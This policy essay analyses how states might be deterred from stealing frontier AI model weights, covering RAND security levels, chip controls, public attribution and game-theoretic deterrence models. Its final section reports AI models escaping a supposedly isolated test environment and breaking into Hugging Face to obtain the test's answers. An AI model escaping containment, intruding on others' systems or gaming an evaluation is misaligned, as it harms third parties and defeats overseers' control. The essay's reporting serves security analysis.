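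To prevent weight theft, American operators might watch a foreign hacking unit from inside its network, warn a developer that the unit was about to target it, and disable the servers the unit planned to use. They would still need private attribution to know which unit to watch, but public attribution would hardly matter because they would not have to prove anything to a court or an ally.

The strategy fits weights imperfectly, however, because one successful campaign is enough to steal a whole frontier model. Fischerkeller and Harknett worry about losses that add up over many campaigns, and a defender who disrupts nine campaigns in ten avoids most of them.

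There is also little evidence that persistent engagement works. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, found no obvious reduction in hostile activity after eight years of the policy. Cyber Command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no adversary that backed down. Fischerkeller and Harknett used much the same evidence against deterrence, and it is weak in both cases because nobody knows how much hacking there would have been otherwise. Healey and Snyder complain that Cyber Command never said what failure would look like, so it can always respond to bad results by asking for more operations.

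Critics of persistent engagement also fear escalation, since each side sees its own intrusions as acceptable and the other's as provocations. According to American intelligence, Vladimir Putin interfered in the 2016 election partly because he took the Panama Papers and the Olympic doping scandal for American operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett, however, expect repeated contact to teach rivals where the limits are. Chatham House, the British policy institute, found no evidence that persistent engagement had caused significant instability, but HCSS, a Dutch research centre, warns that it could provoke new forms of retaliation and speed the spread of offensive tools. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye treats persistent engagement as a way to reinforce deterrence by raising an adversary's costs.

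Healey and Snyder would rather governments build defences than strike back. But they also credit political pressure on China with one of the steepest drops in hostile activity, which counts against the view that only defence works.

### Making weights harder to steal

The most detailed plan for such defenses is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop most attacks by the matching class and any weaker class.

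| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough limit on one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
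| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The classes describe operations, so a single country can appear in more than one. A Chinese or Russian agency mildly interested in a model might mount the kind of operation that SL4 should stop. If its leaders decided they had to have the model, the developer would need SL5.

RAND thought developers could take most of the urgent steps within about a year. It recommended that they keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access them, watch for malicious insiders, and hire outside experts to test the defences. A harder step is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect the weights while chips are using them. In 2024 the leading companies had not fully implemented these measures. RAND also counted one or arguably two leading models that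 had already leaked permanently, citing cases at Meta and the French company Mistral. Those leaks seem to have come from people with authorised access, so defences against foreign hackers would not have stopped them.

Large files take longer to copy, and one of RAND's longer-term proposals uses this to protect weights by physically limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. A connection of one megabit per second can carry roughly 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a fair number of users, but copying a two-terabyte model over it would take about six months. A service with hundreds of millions of users needs far more capacity, though, and each added connection shortens the time a thief needs.

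Companies' statements since 2024 suggest that they are aiming below SL5. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard designed to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but it expressly did not cover state programmes that single out the company. Google DeepMind began using RAND's security levels as targets that year, with stricter ones for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Outsiders can rarely check how close a company has come to meeting its targets. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take about five years to develop and deploy.

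### Making a stolen copy less useful

Denial can also work after a theft, by limiting what the thief can do with the weights. Governments can restrict a thief's computing power by controlling exports of advanced chips, as the United States has done to China since 2022.

How much a chip shortage would hinder a thief depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. RAND put the cost of running a model in 2024 at under $0.005 per thousand tokens (word fragments). (RAND's conversion to $0.0065 per word should read per thousand words.) At half a cent per thousand tokens, a ministry would spend less than $1 million a year for 500 analysts to use a million tokens each per day. Running 100,000 copies around the clock to do research, at 50 tokens a second each, would cost almost $800 million a year. A chip shortage would barely affect the analysts but could make the research programme impossible.

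Chip limits reduce the most valuable use of stolen weights but do not prevent many of the dangerous ones. A state planning mass surveillance or weapons work might need to run only a few copies of a model. Engineers can also compress the model to run on fewer or older chips, though this usually makes it somewhat worse.

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so a state that cannot buy them has more reason to steal a finished model. Chip controls limit what a state can do with stolen weights, but they also limit what it could achieve without stealing. The second effect might be larger for a state with good engineers and just enough chips to run a stolen model.

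### What denial leaves uncovered

Even imperfect defences can make theft unprofitable without a greater threat of punishment. The earlier illustration valued the weights at $5 billion, and the defender had to defeat about 95 per cent of attempts before theft stopped paying. If better security forced the thief to spend $1 billion (RAND's upper limit for the strongest class of attacker) instead of $100 million, the defender would have to defeat only a little over 75 per cent. If a chip shortage also halved the value of the weights, about 55 per cent would be enough.

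The result depends heavily on the value of the weights. If a government expected them to bring a $50 billion advantage, a $1 billion operation would be worth trying even with a one-in-forty chance of success. An intelligence agency has already paid for most of its staff and tools, so the extra cost of one more operation may be far below $1 billion. The states most able to defeat a developer's defences are also likely to value the weights most.

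The best argument for punishment is that defenders cannot reliably block a top-priority operation by a major intelligence agency, and Blagden reserves threats for attacks that cannot be reliably blocked. AI may not solve this problem. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined dozens of ways AI could change hacking and concluded that some would help attackers and others would help defenders, with no single answer overall.

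Threats do not become believable just because defences will fail to stop some thefts. If a government would leave the theft of weights unpunished, as it did the theft of its personnel files, a supporter of blocking theft can still prefer to spend the next dollar on security. This is a strong argument about priorities, but it does not show that attribution is useless, because even a small chance of punishment could deter a state that good defences had already brought close to giving up.

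Developers can narrow the gap without waiting for SL5. RAND's most pessimistic judgment concerns models connected to the internet, and a new model does not have to be connected while its developer is testing it or using it for research. That is also when a copy would be worth most to a rival, since open-weight models soon catch up. Keeping the newest model on an isolated network would lose the developer revenue and slow its researchers, a heavy burden for a company racing its competitors. But the developer would only have to keep the thief out until the weights were no longer worth such an expensive operation.

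## The case that public accusation works on allies, firms and rules

A public accusation can be worth making even if the thief keeps stealing, because it can also influence others. Other AI developers may tighten their security. Allies may join in sanctions, companies may refuse to deal with the thief, and governments may gradually agree that stealing weights is unacceptable.

In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff sorts the effects of public accusation by how long they take to appear. In the short term, an accusation disrupts a particular group of hackers. In the medium term, other states learn from it which operations the accuser objects to. In the long term, repeated accusations may help create international law. The evidence is best for the short-term effect.

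### Warning other targets

A government can warn people about an intrusion without naming the intruder, by publishing the malicious code and the addresses of the servers used. Jon Bateman gives three reasons for adding the name in a chapter of Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution*, a joint study by the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Defenders who know the intruder can guess what it will go after next. They may also spend more on security if they know a foreign state is involved, and the press pays more attention. According to Egloff, the NSA found that defenders responded faster when it named the adversary exploiting a particular flaw. This is direct evidence, but the NSA was assessing its own work.

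Publicly naming the thief would help other firms less after a theft of weights than after an attack on common software. A flaw in common software may affect tens of thousands of organisations, and a public announcement is the only practical way to reach them all. Only a few companies have frontier weights, and an official could phone them all in a morning. A public warning would mostly help the businesses that work with them, such as data-centre operators and contractors.

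Exposure can also disrupt the intruders, as it did the Careto and Icefog campaigns. Columbia University researchers found that public disclosures about nine hacking groups had not deterred them, though pauses in the groups' operations suggested some disruption. A spy agency that spent millions on secret tools loses a lot when someone publishes them, whereas an intruder who logged in with an employee's stolen password loses almost nothing. A pause would benefit an AI developer mainly by protecting its next model.

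### Giving allies grounds to act

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) compares 164 official accusations by the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan, beginning with the American indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014. Governments coordinated 25 of these accusations to some degree, first in December 2017, when three of the four countries blamed North Korea for the WannaCry ransomware. All four have blamed the same culprit for the same operation only once, in July 2021, when they accused Chinese hackers of breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers. Germany took part through a European Union statement.

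Coordination has become more common, so governments clearly can persuade allies to speak together, but it is harder to show that the allies then act together. An American official called the 2021 announcement the first time NATO had condemned Chinese cyber activity, but NATO's statement expressed solidarity with the victims and acknowledged that Britain, Canada and the United States had blamed China. A joint EU attribution needs the agreement of all 27 members, but the EU can legally sanction hackers without one.

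A long list of signatories can also exaggerate how many governments have checked the evidence. An unnamed Japanese official told the press that Japan's statement on WannaCry drew on classified American intelligence, and Ariel Levite and June Lee write in the Carnegie–Shanghai study that some reluctant allies name culprits because Washington asks them to. Egloff thinks coalitions make an accusation more credible when the evidence is secret. But if ten governments repeat one agency's finding, an outsider has little more evidence than that agency's word, and two governments that had investigated separately would be more convincing.

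The Netherlands had much better evidence to share in 2018. That April, Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car full of hacking equipment outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The Dutch government expelled them and said nothing publicly until October, which gave it and Britain time to gather support. It then released images of the men's passports, their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from their barracks to the airport in Moscow. Within a day, seventeen other states had backed the accusation in some form. The Dutch had seized the evidence from a car, so publishing it revealed few intelligence methods, but someone who copies weights from another continent leaves nothing comparable to seize.

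Allies could greatly increase the penalty for stealing weights, since running a model takes chips. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and Japan supplies essential equipment and materials. If all three cut off a thief, the harm (P in the thief's calculation) could be much greater than anything Washington could inflict alone. But they already restrict some of this trade with China, and their own companies would lose sales if they cut more. An ally that would sign a statement without seeing proof might still want it before giving up exports.

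### Making companies and investors wary

An accusation might also scare off a thief's business partners. If a company sold a product built on stolen weights, customers might fear lawsuits and investors might fear sanctions. This argument is mostly theoretical. The chipmaker Fujian Jinhua lost its American suppliers after the United States restricted exports to it, so its case is weak evidence of what bad publicity alone would do.

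The evidence is better that accusations hurt the companies named as victims. In October 2018 Bloomberg reported that China had planted spying devices in products made by Supermicro, an American server company. Supermicro's shares lost about 40 per cent of their value in a day, though Apple told Congress that the story was false. An AI developer has to expect investors to treat news of a theft as a sign of weak security, which gives it a reason to keep quiet.

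Levite and Lee also warn that blaming a state may let insurers treat an attack as an act of war and refuse to pay. After several governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, a destructive program that spread around the world in 2017, insurers used this argument against the drug company Merck, which had lost about $1.4 billion. New Jersey courts sided with Merck after years of litigation. Copying model weights looks far less like war than wiping thousands of computers, so the risk for an AI developer is probably smaller.

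Accusations can also affect individuals. An indicted hacker faces limits on travel and may be rejected by legitimate security companies, though some hackers are proud of being indicted. Bateman reports that many American experts think the effect on individuals has weakened as accusations have become routine. It might be stronger for the engineers a state needs to run a stolen model. Many AI researchers publish papers, attend foreign conferences and hope to work abroad, so they have more to lose than a career intelligence officer.

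### Accusations as proposals for rules

Officials often call public accusation "naming and shaming". In *Beyond Naming and Shaming*, Finnemore and Hollis (2020) observe that the increase in naming has not obviously produced much shame, since accused states deny the charge or decline to comment and then carry on. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr, who reviewed the article for the online law journal Jotwell, summarizes their explanation that shaming depends on a rule people already accept, and states have few such rules about hacking. A government accused of torture, by contrast, denies the facts or disputes how the rule applies, but it does not defend torture.

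Finnemore and Hollis treat an accusation as an "opening bid" for a new rule. The accuser implies that no state should do what the accused has done, and other governments accept, narrow or reject that rule. If enough states make the same complaint for long enough, and come to see the conduct as illegal as well as unwelcome, the rule may become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty.

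The process would be slow, and it is hard to tell whether it is working. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* uses records of official accusations since 2000 to argue that they can cumulatively shape what states do. However, more accusations mainly show that the accusers object, not that anyone else has accepted or obeyed the rule. Every UN member agreed in 2021 to a framework for responsible behaviour in cyberspace, but CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* argues that such agreement is not enough by itself.

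The United States also tends not to say which rule an operation broke. Bateman found that its statements usually call an operation "irresponsible" or "destabilizing" instead, partly because Washington may want to run similar operations. For example, Russia's SolarWinds operation reached American agencies through a software supplier. The United States called it malicious but did not say that it violated any international principle. Egloff advises governments that want to develop international law to say exactly which rule an intruder broke, as Georgia did when it called Russian intrusions a violation of its sovereignty.

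The wording of the first official accusation over frontier weights could therefore matter a good deal. The accuser could cite an agreed rule if it objected to the theft of a company's secrets, but not if it objected to the danger of a powerful model without safeguards or to spying in general.

### Whether the rule against commercial theft covers weights

In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets and other confidential business information "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or ...". The rest of the G20 group of major economies has accepted the same principle. It distinguishes commercial theft from spying for national security, which it leaves states free to do. China had previously rejected that distinction.

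Frontier weights are clearly confidential business information. The intent behind a theft is harder to establish, because the same file can be useful to an army and to a company.

| What the state wants the weights for | Does the 2015 rule cover the theft? |
|---|---|
| A national AI company will sell access to the model | Yes |
| An intelligence agency will use it to sort intercepted messages | No |
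| The army will use it to design weapons | No |
| A company will run it under a military contract | Unclear, because the company gains but the purpose may be military |
| A state laboratory will use it to speed up AI research for everyone | Unclear, because the state may want both kinds of advantage |

The break-in would look the same in all five cases, so investigators would have to infer the intent from what happened next. Even a fingerprint match in a commercial product would not prove why the state stole the weights, since a ministry might take them for its own use and share them a year later. A government accused of stealing a frontier model could usually claim a plausible military purpose, which might well be true, while one accused of stealing a paint formula would struggle to invent one.

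The rule currently covers theft for a commercial product but arguably not theft for secret government use, which may be worth more to the thief. Governments could close this gap by treating any theft from a private company as commercial, whatever its purpose. That would be simple to apply, but the United States would probably resist it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had broken into the networks of China's Huawei and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, and American officials would not want to give up such targets.

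A narrower rule might be easier to agree on. Levite and colleagues suggest that China and the United States set standards for how their spies operate, since neither will stop spying. One such standard could forbid a state that steals model weights from publishing them, selling them or letting criminals obtain them. Every government has some reason to want this, because its enemies could benefit from a stolen model without safeguards. Outsiders could also use a model's fingerprint to detect a violation of the standard. But the standard would only limit the harm from a theft, not discourage it.

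### Chinese objections and Chinese accusations

The Chinese contributors to the Carnegie–Shanghai study mostly think American accusations do more harm than good. Lu Chuanying writes that Beijing cannot tell whether an accusation is an attempt to set rules, a prelude to sanctions or a move in domestic politics. Like Clingendael, Lu sees a double standard in American complaints about spying. Lu cites as an exaggeration an American claim that China had stolen data on COVID-19 vaccines, when the evidence showed only that hackers had looked for weaknesses in vaccine makers' networks.

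Fan Yang argues on legal grounds that an accusation without evidence is easy to make, so it is a weak signal of resolve and does little to justify retaliation. Fan Yang wants accusers to consult the accused state privately, then publish enough evidence for others to check, with "clear and convincing" evidence as the default standard. Some Western scholars want much the same. Eichensehr (2020) argues that international law should require enough evidence for others to cross-check an accusation, and criticises the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands for blocking such standards. Rupp and Paulus found that only some of the accusations they studied mentioned evidence.

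The American reply is that the Chinese government controls its networks well enough to know whether an accusation is true, and that no country would give up its best sources to prove one. Bateman also found no case where the United States publicly blamed a foreign government and was later proved wrong. The American reply is a good answer to Beijing but a poor one to Brazil or Indonesia, which cannot tell whether an accusation is true. Private consultation over stolen weights would also give the thief time to move or alter the model before anyone could test it.

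Xu Manshu argues that accusations invite revenge, and suggests that ransomware attacks on American companies in 2021 could be seen as Russian retaliation for American operations. The argument rests mainly on timing. President Biden said at the time that American intelligence had no evidence of Russian government involvement in the best-known attack, on the Colonial fuel pipeline. Xu Manshu, who like Libicki prefers defence, makes a better-supported point that attacks have continued despite years of accusations.

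Lu wrote in 2022 that China's government had made no public attributions, apart from joining the condemnation of American surveillance after the Snowden leaks. Rupp and Paulus, however, date the first Chinese attributions to 2020, and by September 2022 China was accusing the NSA of breaking into a university that does military research. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three alleged NSA agents, accused them of attacks on the Asian Winter Games, and offered a reward for help in catching them. That October, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time, and said the campaign began by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service.

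China has thus adopted a practice that its own scholars criticised, including the naming of individual officers. This suggests that Beijing sees some use in it, if only as a reply to American charges. *Striking the Right Balance* (Rupp, 2024) notes that Russia now makes public attributions too. Neither of China's 2025 accusations is known to have changed what the NSA does. Anyone who expects American accusations to have more effect on China needs a reason to think Beijing is more easily embarrassed than Washington.

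### What an accusation costs

The evidence behind an accusation may show the intruders how the accuser caught them. If that evidence came from a spy inside their agency or a tap on their network, the accuser could lose a source that would have warned it of the next theft. A fingerprint planted in the model has a similar weakness, because the developer has to reveal the secret passphrase to let outsiders repeat the test, and the thief can then train the model to stop responding to it. A developer could plant several passphrases and reveal one at a time, but each works as public proof only once or so.

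Intruders may also learn from exposure, as from punishment, how to avoid being caught. Bateman adds that the accused state may retaliate, that the public may demand a stronger response than the government wants to give, and that naming some operations may imply approval of the rest.

Frequent accusations with little punishment may also lead states to stop fearing exposure, as Rid and Buchanan worry. Kello (2021), in *Cyber legalism*, describes a "punishment problem" in which Western leaders keep warning that attacks are grave while the attacks continue. The worry is reasonable but hard to test. Bateman notes that the United States now rarely makes an accusation without also taking another step, such as imposing sanctions, though critics think these measures do too little harm to matter.

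More accusations are therefore not always better, and Egloff advises governments to decide in advance which intrusions to name publicly and which not to. The theft of a frontier model would be an obvious one to name, if the government had a punishment ready.

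## Does surer identification strengthen a threat? What formal models show

In some game-theoretic models of how governments decide whether to punish and how attackers anticipate those decisions, better identification leads to more attacks. Most arguments about attribution rest on the assumption that a threat gets stronger as the victim gets better at identifying thieves. This is true in the inequality s·V − c > q·r·P whenever r is above zero, but r is fixed there. A real government decides whether to punish partly by how sure it is and whom else it suspects, and thieves can anticipate this.

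### How the defender and the suspects decide

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga and colleagues model one defender facing any number of potential attackers. In each round, at most one attacker gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees some evidence, or nothing unusual, and decides which suspects to punish, if any.

The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while Stuxnet was damaging its centrifuges. It can blame the wrong party. In 1998 American officials at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military networks, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. It can also see an attack where there was none. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party in Michigan.

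Punishing a guilty suspect is worth y to the defender, and punishing an innocent one is worth y − 1, where y is between 0 and 1. If the defender thinks a suspect is guilty with probability b, punishment is worth y − (1 − b) on average, so the defender punishes when b is greater than 1 − y. If y is 0.25, the defender must be more than 75 per cent sure of guilt before it punishes.

An attacker compares its gain from attacking, x, with the harm of punishment, which the model sets at 1. It attacks if

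x > (chance of punishment if it attacks) − (chance of punishment if it does not)

The earlier inequality left out the chance that an innocent state is punished. This chance matters because, as Schelling argued, a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to hold back.

The defender's belief b depends on the evidence and on how often each suspect tends to attack. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender is quicker to blame it for any intrusion and slower to blame the others. The others then run less risk, so they attack more too. Russian military intelligence exploited this when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, since North Korea was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures.

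Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. The model therefore cannot have both a fairly peaceful equilibrium and another in which everybody attacks. Suspicion is relative, so if every state doubled its attacks, none would look less guilty than before.

### Two suspects, worked through

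In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. Each suspect can attack in a third of rounds, and neither can in the remaining third. Israel gains 1 from an attack in 80 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the rest. Saudi Arabia gains 1 in half of cases and 0.25 in the rest. Iran needs to be more than 75 per cent sure who attacked before it retaliates. There are no false alarms.

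| Attack | Iran misses it | Evidence looks Israeli | Evidence looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Israel, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| By Israel, after Iran improves detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| By Saudi Arabia | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Suppose at first that each state attacks only when its gain is 1. When the evidence looks Israeli, the weight on Israel as the attacker is 0.8 × 2/3, or 0.533, and the weight on Saudi Arabia is 0.5 × 1/3, or 0.167. Israel's share of the total is 76 per cent, just enough for Iran to punish it. Saudi-looking evidence can only come from Saudi Arabia. Iran therefore punishes two-thirds of Israeli attacks and one-third of Saudi attacks, which deters both states when their gains are small. No state has a reason to change its strategy, so this is the equilibrium.

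A small change to these numbers shows how one suspect's attacks can protect another from punishment. If 60 per cent of cases, instead of 50, give Saudi Arabia a gain of 1, Israel's share of the suspicion falls to 73 per cent and Iran is no longer willing to punish it. Israel would then start attacking for small gains as well, which would make it more suspect again. In equilibrium, Iran punishes Israel for Israeli-looking attacks three-quarters of the time, and Israel attacks at 90 per cent of its opportunities, up from 80, even though its own gains have not changed.

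Suppose, with the original numbers, that Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Saudi-looking evidence now comes from Israel more often than from Saudi Arabia, and Iran cannot be 75 per cent sure of either. It stops punishing anyone for Saudi-looking attacks, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of the extra Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran can be only 62 per cent sure that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel. It stops punishing Israel too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity. Iran's better detection therefore raises the chance of an attack in any round from 43 to 67 per cent.

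In the example, Iran is at first barely sure enough to punish, so a little extra doubt has a large effect. This shows that better detection can backfire, but not how often.

### Which improvements help

Baliga and colleagues work out which kinds of improvement always strengthen deterrence in their model and which can weaken it.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence | Reason |
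|---|---|---|
| It detects more attacks whose culprit is clear | Helps | It punishes more attackers without suspecting anyone else |
| It has fewer false alarms | Helps | An alarm is better evidence of guilt, and attacking adds more to the risk of punishment |
| It detects more attacks of every kind and identifies culprits as well as before | Helps | Any given alarm is more likely to be real |
| It stops noticing attacks that it could not pin on the culprit | Helps | Those attacks no longer confuse the evidence against other suspects |
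| It detects more attacks whose culprit is hard to identify | Can backfire | They cast doubt on evidence that used to justify punishment |
| It gets better evidence where it already had enough to punish | Can backfire | Weaker evidence without the new proof becomes less convincing |

The paper's last result is that a new way to identify an attacker can weaken deterrence, even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States punishes North Korea when it detects an attack from North Korean servers, although some of these alarms are false. It then discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use and that it can find in a quarter of their attacks. Finding the code makes officials certain, but not finding it makes them doubt that there was an attack, since they might have expected the code to be there. With the paper's numbers, the chance that North Korea is punished for an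 attack falls from 50 to 42 per cent, and it attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. A fingerprint test for stolen weights could backfire in the same way.

The United States also punishes North Korea by mistake less often, so it is worse off overall only if attacks do enough damage, as the theft of a frontier model probably would. The result also requires North Korea to know about the discovery, because an improvement that attackers don't know about can only help the defender.

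### Committing to punish in advance

A government that can commit to its response in advance avoids this problem, because it can keep punishing on the same evidence as before. It can also threaten more punishment than it would want to carry out after an attack. By then punishment can no longer prevent the attack, so a government that decides case by case gives deterrence too little weight. In the model, commitment never leads any attacker to attack more.

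A fixed policy can deter more attacks even if the defender punishes less often after some kinds of evidence. In one example, a defender without a fixed policy punishes half the time after either moderate or strong evidence, and the attacker attacks at every opportunity. With a policy, the defender punishes three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after moderate evidence, and the attacker attacks at only half of its opportunities. (The paper says a quarter, which is correct only if it counts rounds in which the attacker has no opportunity.) Because the policy deters attacks, moderate evidence is now more likely to be a false alarm.

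Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, recommend retaliating aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and holding back when it isn't. They open with a scenario similar to weight theft, in which someone steals the plans for a fighter jet and the intrusion seems to come from China, but others could easily have faked that. Their argument supports the proposal in *AI Security Priorities* to decide on responses before a theft, though the policy should also set how much evidence each response requires. Their argument also counts against proposals to hold a government responsible for any attack from its territory, because a server's location is weak evidence of who is behind an attack.

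The threats should also focus on the states most likely to change their behaviour, which are not necessarily the most aggressive. If the United States watched only China and Russia, other states could attack more safely, and their attacks would make Chinese and Russian ones harder to identify.

In the model, adding a harsher penalty always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because a defender who is unsure who attacked may use the mild penalty where it would otherwise have used the harsh one. An indictment that keeps a hacker from travelling could therefore weaken deterrence if a president chose it instead of sanctions, but it would strengthen deterrence if the president would otherwise have done nothing.

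### Claiming the power to retaliate

A state cannot show off a cyber weapon the way it can parade missiles, because doing so would reveal the flaw the weapon exploits and the target would fix it. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, ask whether claims about strength that nobody can check still deter. In their model, the defender is either strong or weak, claims to be one or the other, and can lie without penalty. As in the other model, the defender may misread the evidence of an attack.

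The defender is never fully truthful in equilibrium, because either a strong or a weak defender would gain by lying if the attacker believed the lie. But claims can still carry some information if strong defenders always claim to be strong and weak ones only sometimes do. In one example from the working paper *Deterrence and Cheap Talk* (2019), such claims reduce the chance of an attack from 77 to 72 per cent. In another, they raise it from 26 to 73 per cent, yet the defender is slightly better off because it punishes an innocent party less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong and gains most from retaliating.

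Neither example applies well to weight theft. In both, when there has been no attack, the defender still sees signs of one about half the time. A strong defender also recovers 90 per cent of its loss by retaliating, which makes sense if retaliation interrupts an ongoing attack. Retaliating against a state that has already copied a model recovers almost nothing, so an AI developer's government has no reason to welcome more thefts. Only the finding that unverifiable threats can deter a little still applies.

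### When a victim should assign blame

Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, are more sceptical about attribution. In their "blame game", an attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it. The victim may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable, either because it cannot convincingly identify the attacker or because it cannot tell whether blame would do any damage.

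A victim that knows the attacker is vulnerable always blames it. If it knows the attacker is invulnerable, it speaks up only when silence would cost it more, for example because the public is demanding a response. A victim that doesn't know has to guess. Let v be its estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable, g the gain from blaming a vulnerable attacker, C the cost of blaming an invulnerable one, and n the cost of saying nothing. It should blame the attacker if

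v > (C − n) / (g + C)

If C is 4, g is 2 and n is 1, the victim should speak up when it thinks the attacker is more than 50 per cent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger raises n to 3, a chance of 17 per cent is enough, although the evidence is the same.

This helps explain why victims sometimes keep quiet about attackers they could identify. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. Syria could not retaliate, and accusing Israel without retaliating would have made Syria look weak.

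An invulnerable attacker always attacks, however good the victim's evidence is. Edwards and colleagues conclude that a victim rarely benefits from getting better at attribution and should try to reduce what the attacker gains or increase what it loses when blamed. That goes somewhat beyond their results. Suppose a vulnerable attacker gains 2 from an attack and loses 10 if blamed, and the victim assigns blame only when it knows who attacked. The attacker then holds back if it thinks the victim is more than 20 per cent likely to know. Better attribution could raise that chance from 10 to 30 per cent and prevent the attack. If the gain is larger than the loss, better attribution makes no difference.

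### Applying the models to stolen weights

Few states could carry out the kind of operation that RAND's highest security level is meant to stop. With fewer suspects, a victim is less likely to blame the wrong one, so better detection of weight theft is more likely to help than in the Iranian example. A developer that now misses most thefts would also gain a lot from noticing them. But even when there are few suspects, a thief can escape blame if another state is the obvious one. Experts suspected the Chinese government of Titan Rain, a series of intrusions into American systems, but according to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, rogue Chinese civilians or another country imitating China could have been responsible. If Washington assumed that China was behind every theft of weights, a Russian or even an allied service could steal them fairly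 safely.

The value of the weights is a bigger problem. In the earlier illustration, an expected gain of $2.4 billion against a $2 billion punishment makes x 1.2 in Baliga's model, so the theft is worthwhile however strong the evidence. If punishment cost the thief $8 billion, x would be 0.3, and the theft would stop being worthwhile once it raised the chance of punishment by more than 30 percentage points. Better attribution could then deter the theft. A thief that no penalty can deter also makes other potential thieves bolder, because it draws suspicion away from them.

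The models fit least well when the defender holds back for political reasons. Baliga and colleagues assume that y, the defender's net gain from punishing the true attacker, is never negative, so a defender that is certain who attacked always wants to punish. They make this assumption to separate the problem of attribution from the older problem of credibility, but credibility may be the main problem for weight theft. The Stimson Center calls cyber deterrence primarily "a question of political resolve". If punishing China would hurt Washington more than it helped even when China's guilt was certain, y would be negative and no amount of evidence would make Washington want to punish.

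Evidence might change y, though, if it persuaded allies to join sanctions. The model cannot show whether this would happen, because its value of y does not depend on the evidence. So it leaves open whether governments hold back because they are unsure who the culprit is.

### The Hugging Face breach and the list of suspects

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually take days. It had also told law enforcement, but it did not know who was behind the agent or which model was running it. The company supposed there were "initiating humans" who had not yet got involved, according to a quotation in Fortune (2026).

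Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. It had been testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to be isolated. The models escaped, worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and that OpenAI's staff began to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18 July. OpenAI says that its security team discovered the activity internally, but on that timeline the discovery came after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

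Hugging Face quickly established how the intruder had got in, but the public learned who it was because OpenAI disclosed it. A state that had stolen weights would not have done so. The available clues made the usual suspects less likely but did not identify anyone else. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets rather than looking for anything a human thief could sell. Vinh Nguyen told Tech Policy Press that he had expected an attack like this to come from a cybercriminal group.

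Investigators now have to consider that an AI company's agent may have carried out an intrusion that nobody ordered. Even a small chance of this can matter. In the Iranian example, Iran was 76 per cent sure of Israel and needed to be more than 75 per cent sure. If a third suspect were behind just 2 per cent of the attacks that looked Israeli, Iran's confidence would fall below that threshold. Most real cases will not be that close, but a government reluctant to punish may welcome another explanation.

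Threats of sanctions cannot deter runaway AI agents, although the companies that run them can be pushed to contain them. For a government trying to deter states, intrusions by these agents work like false alarms, which weaken deterrence in Baliga's model. AI companies could therefore make threats against states a little more effective by containing their agents and keeping records good enough to quickly rule them out as the source of an intrusion.

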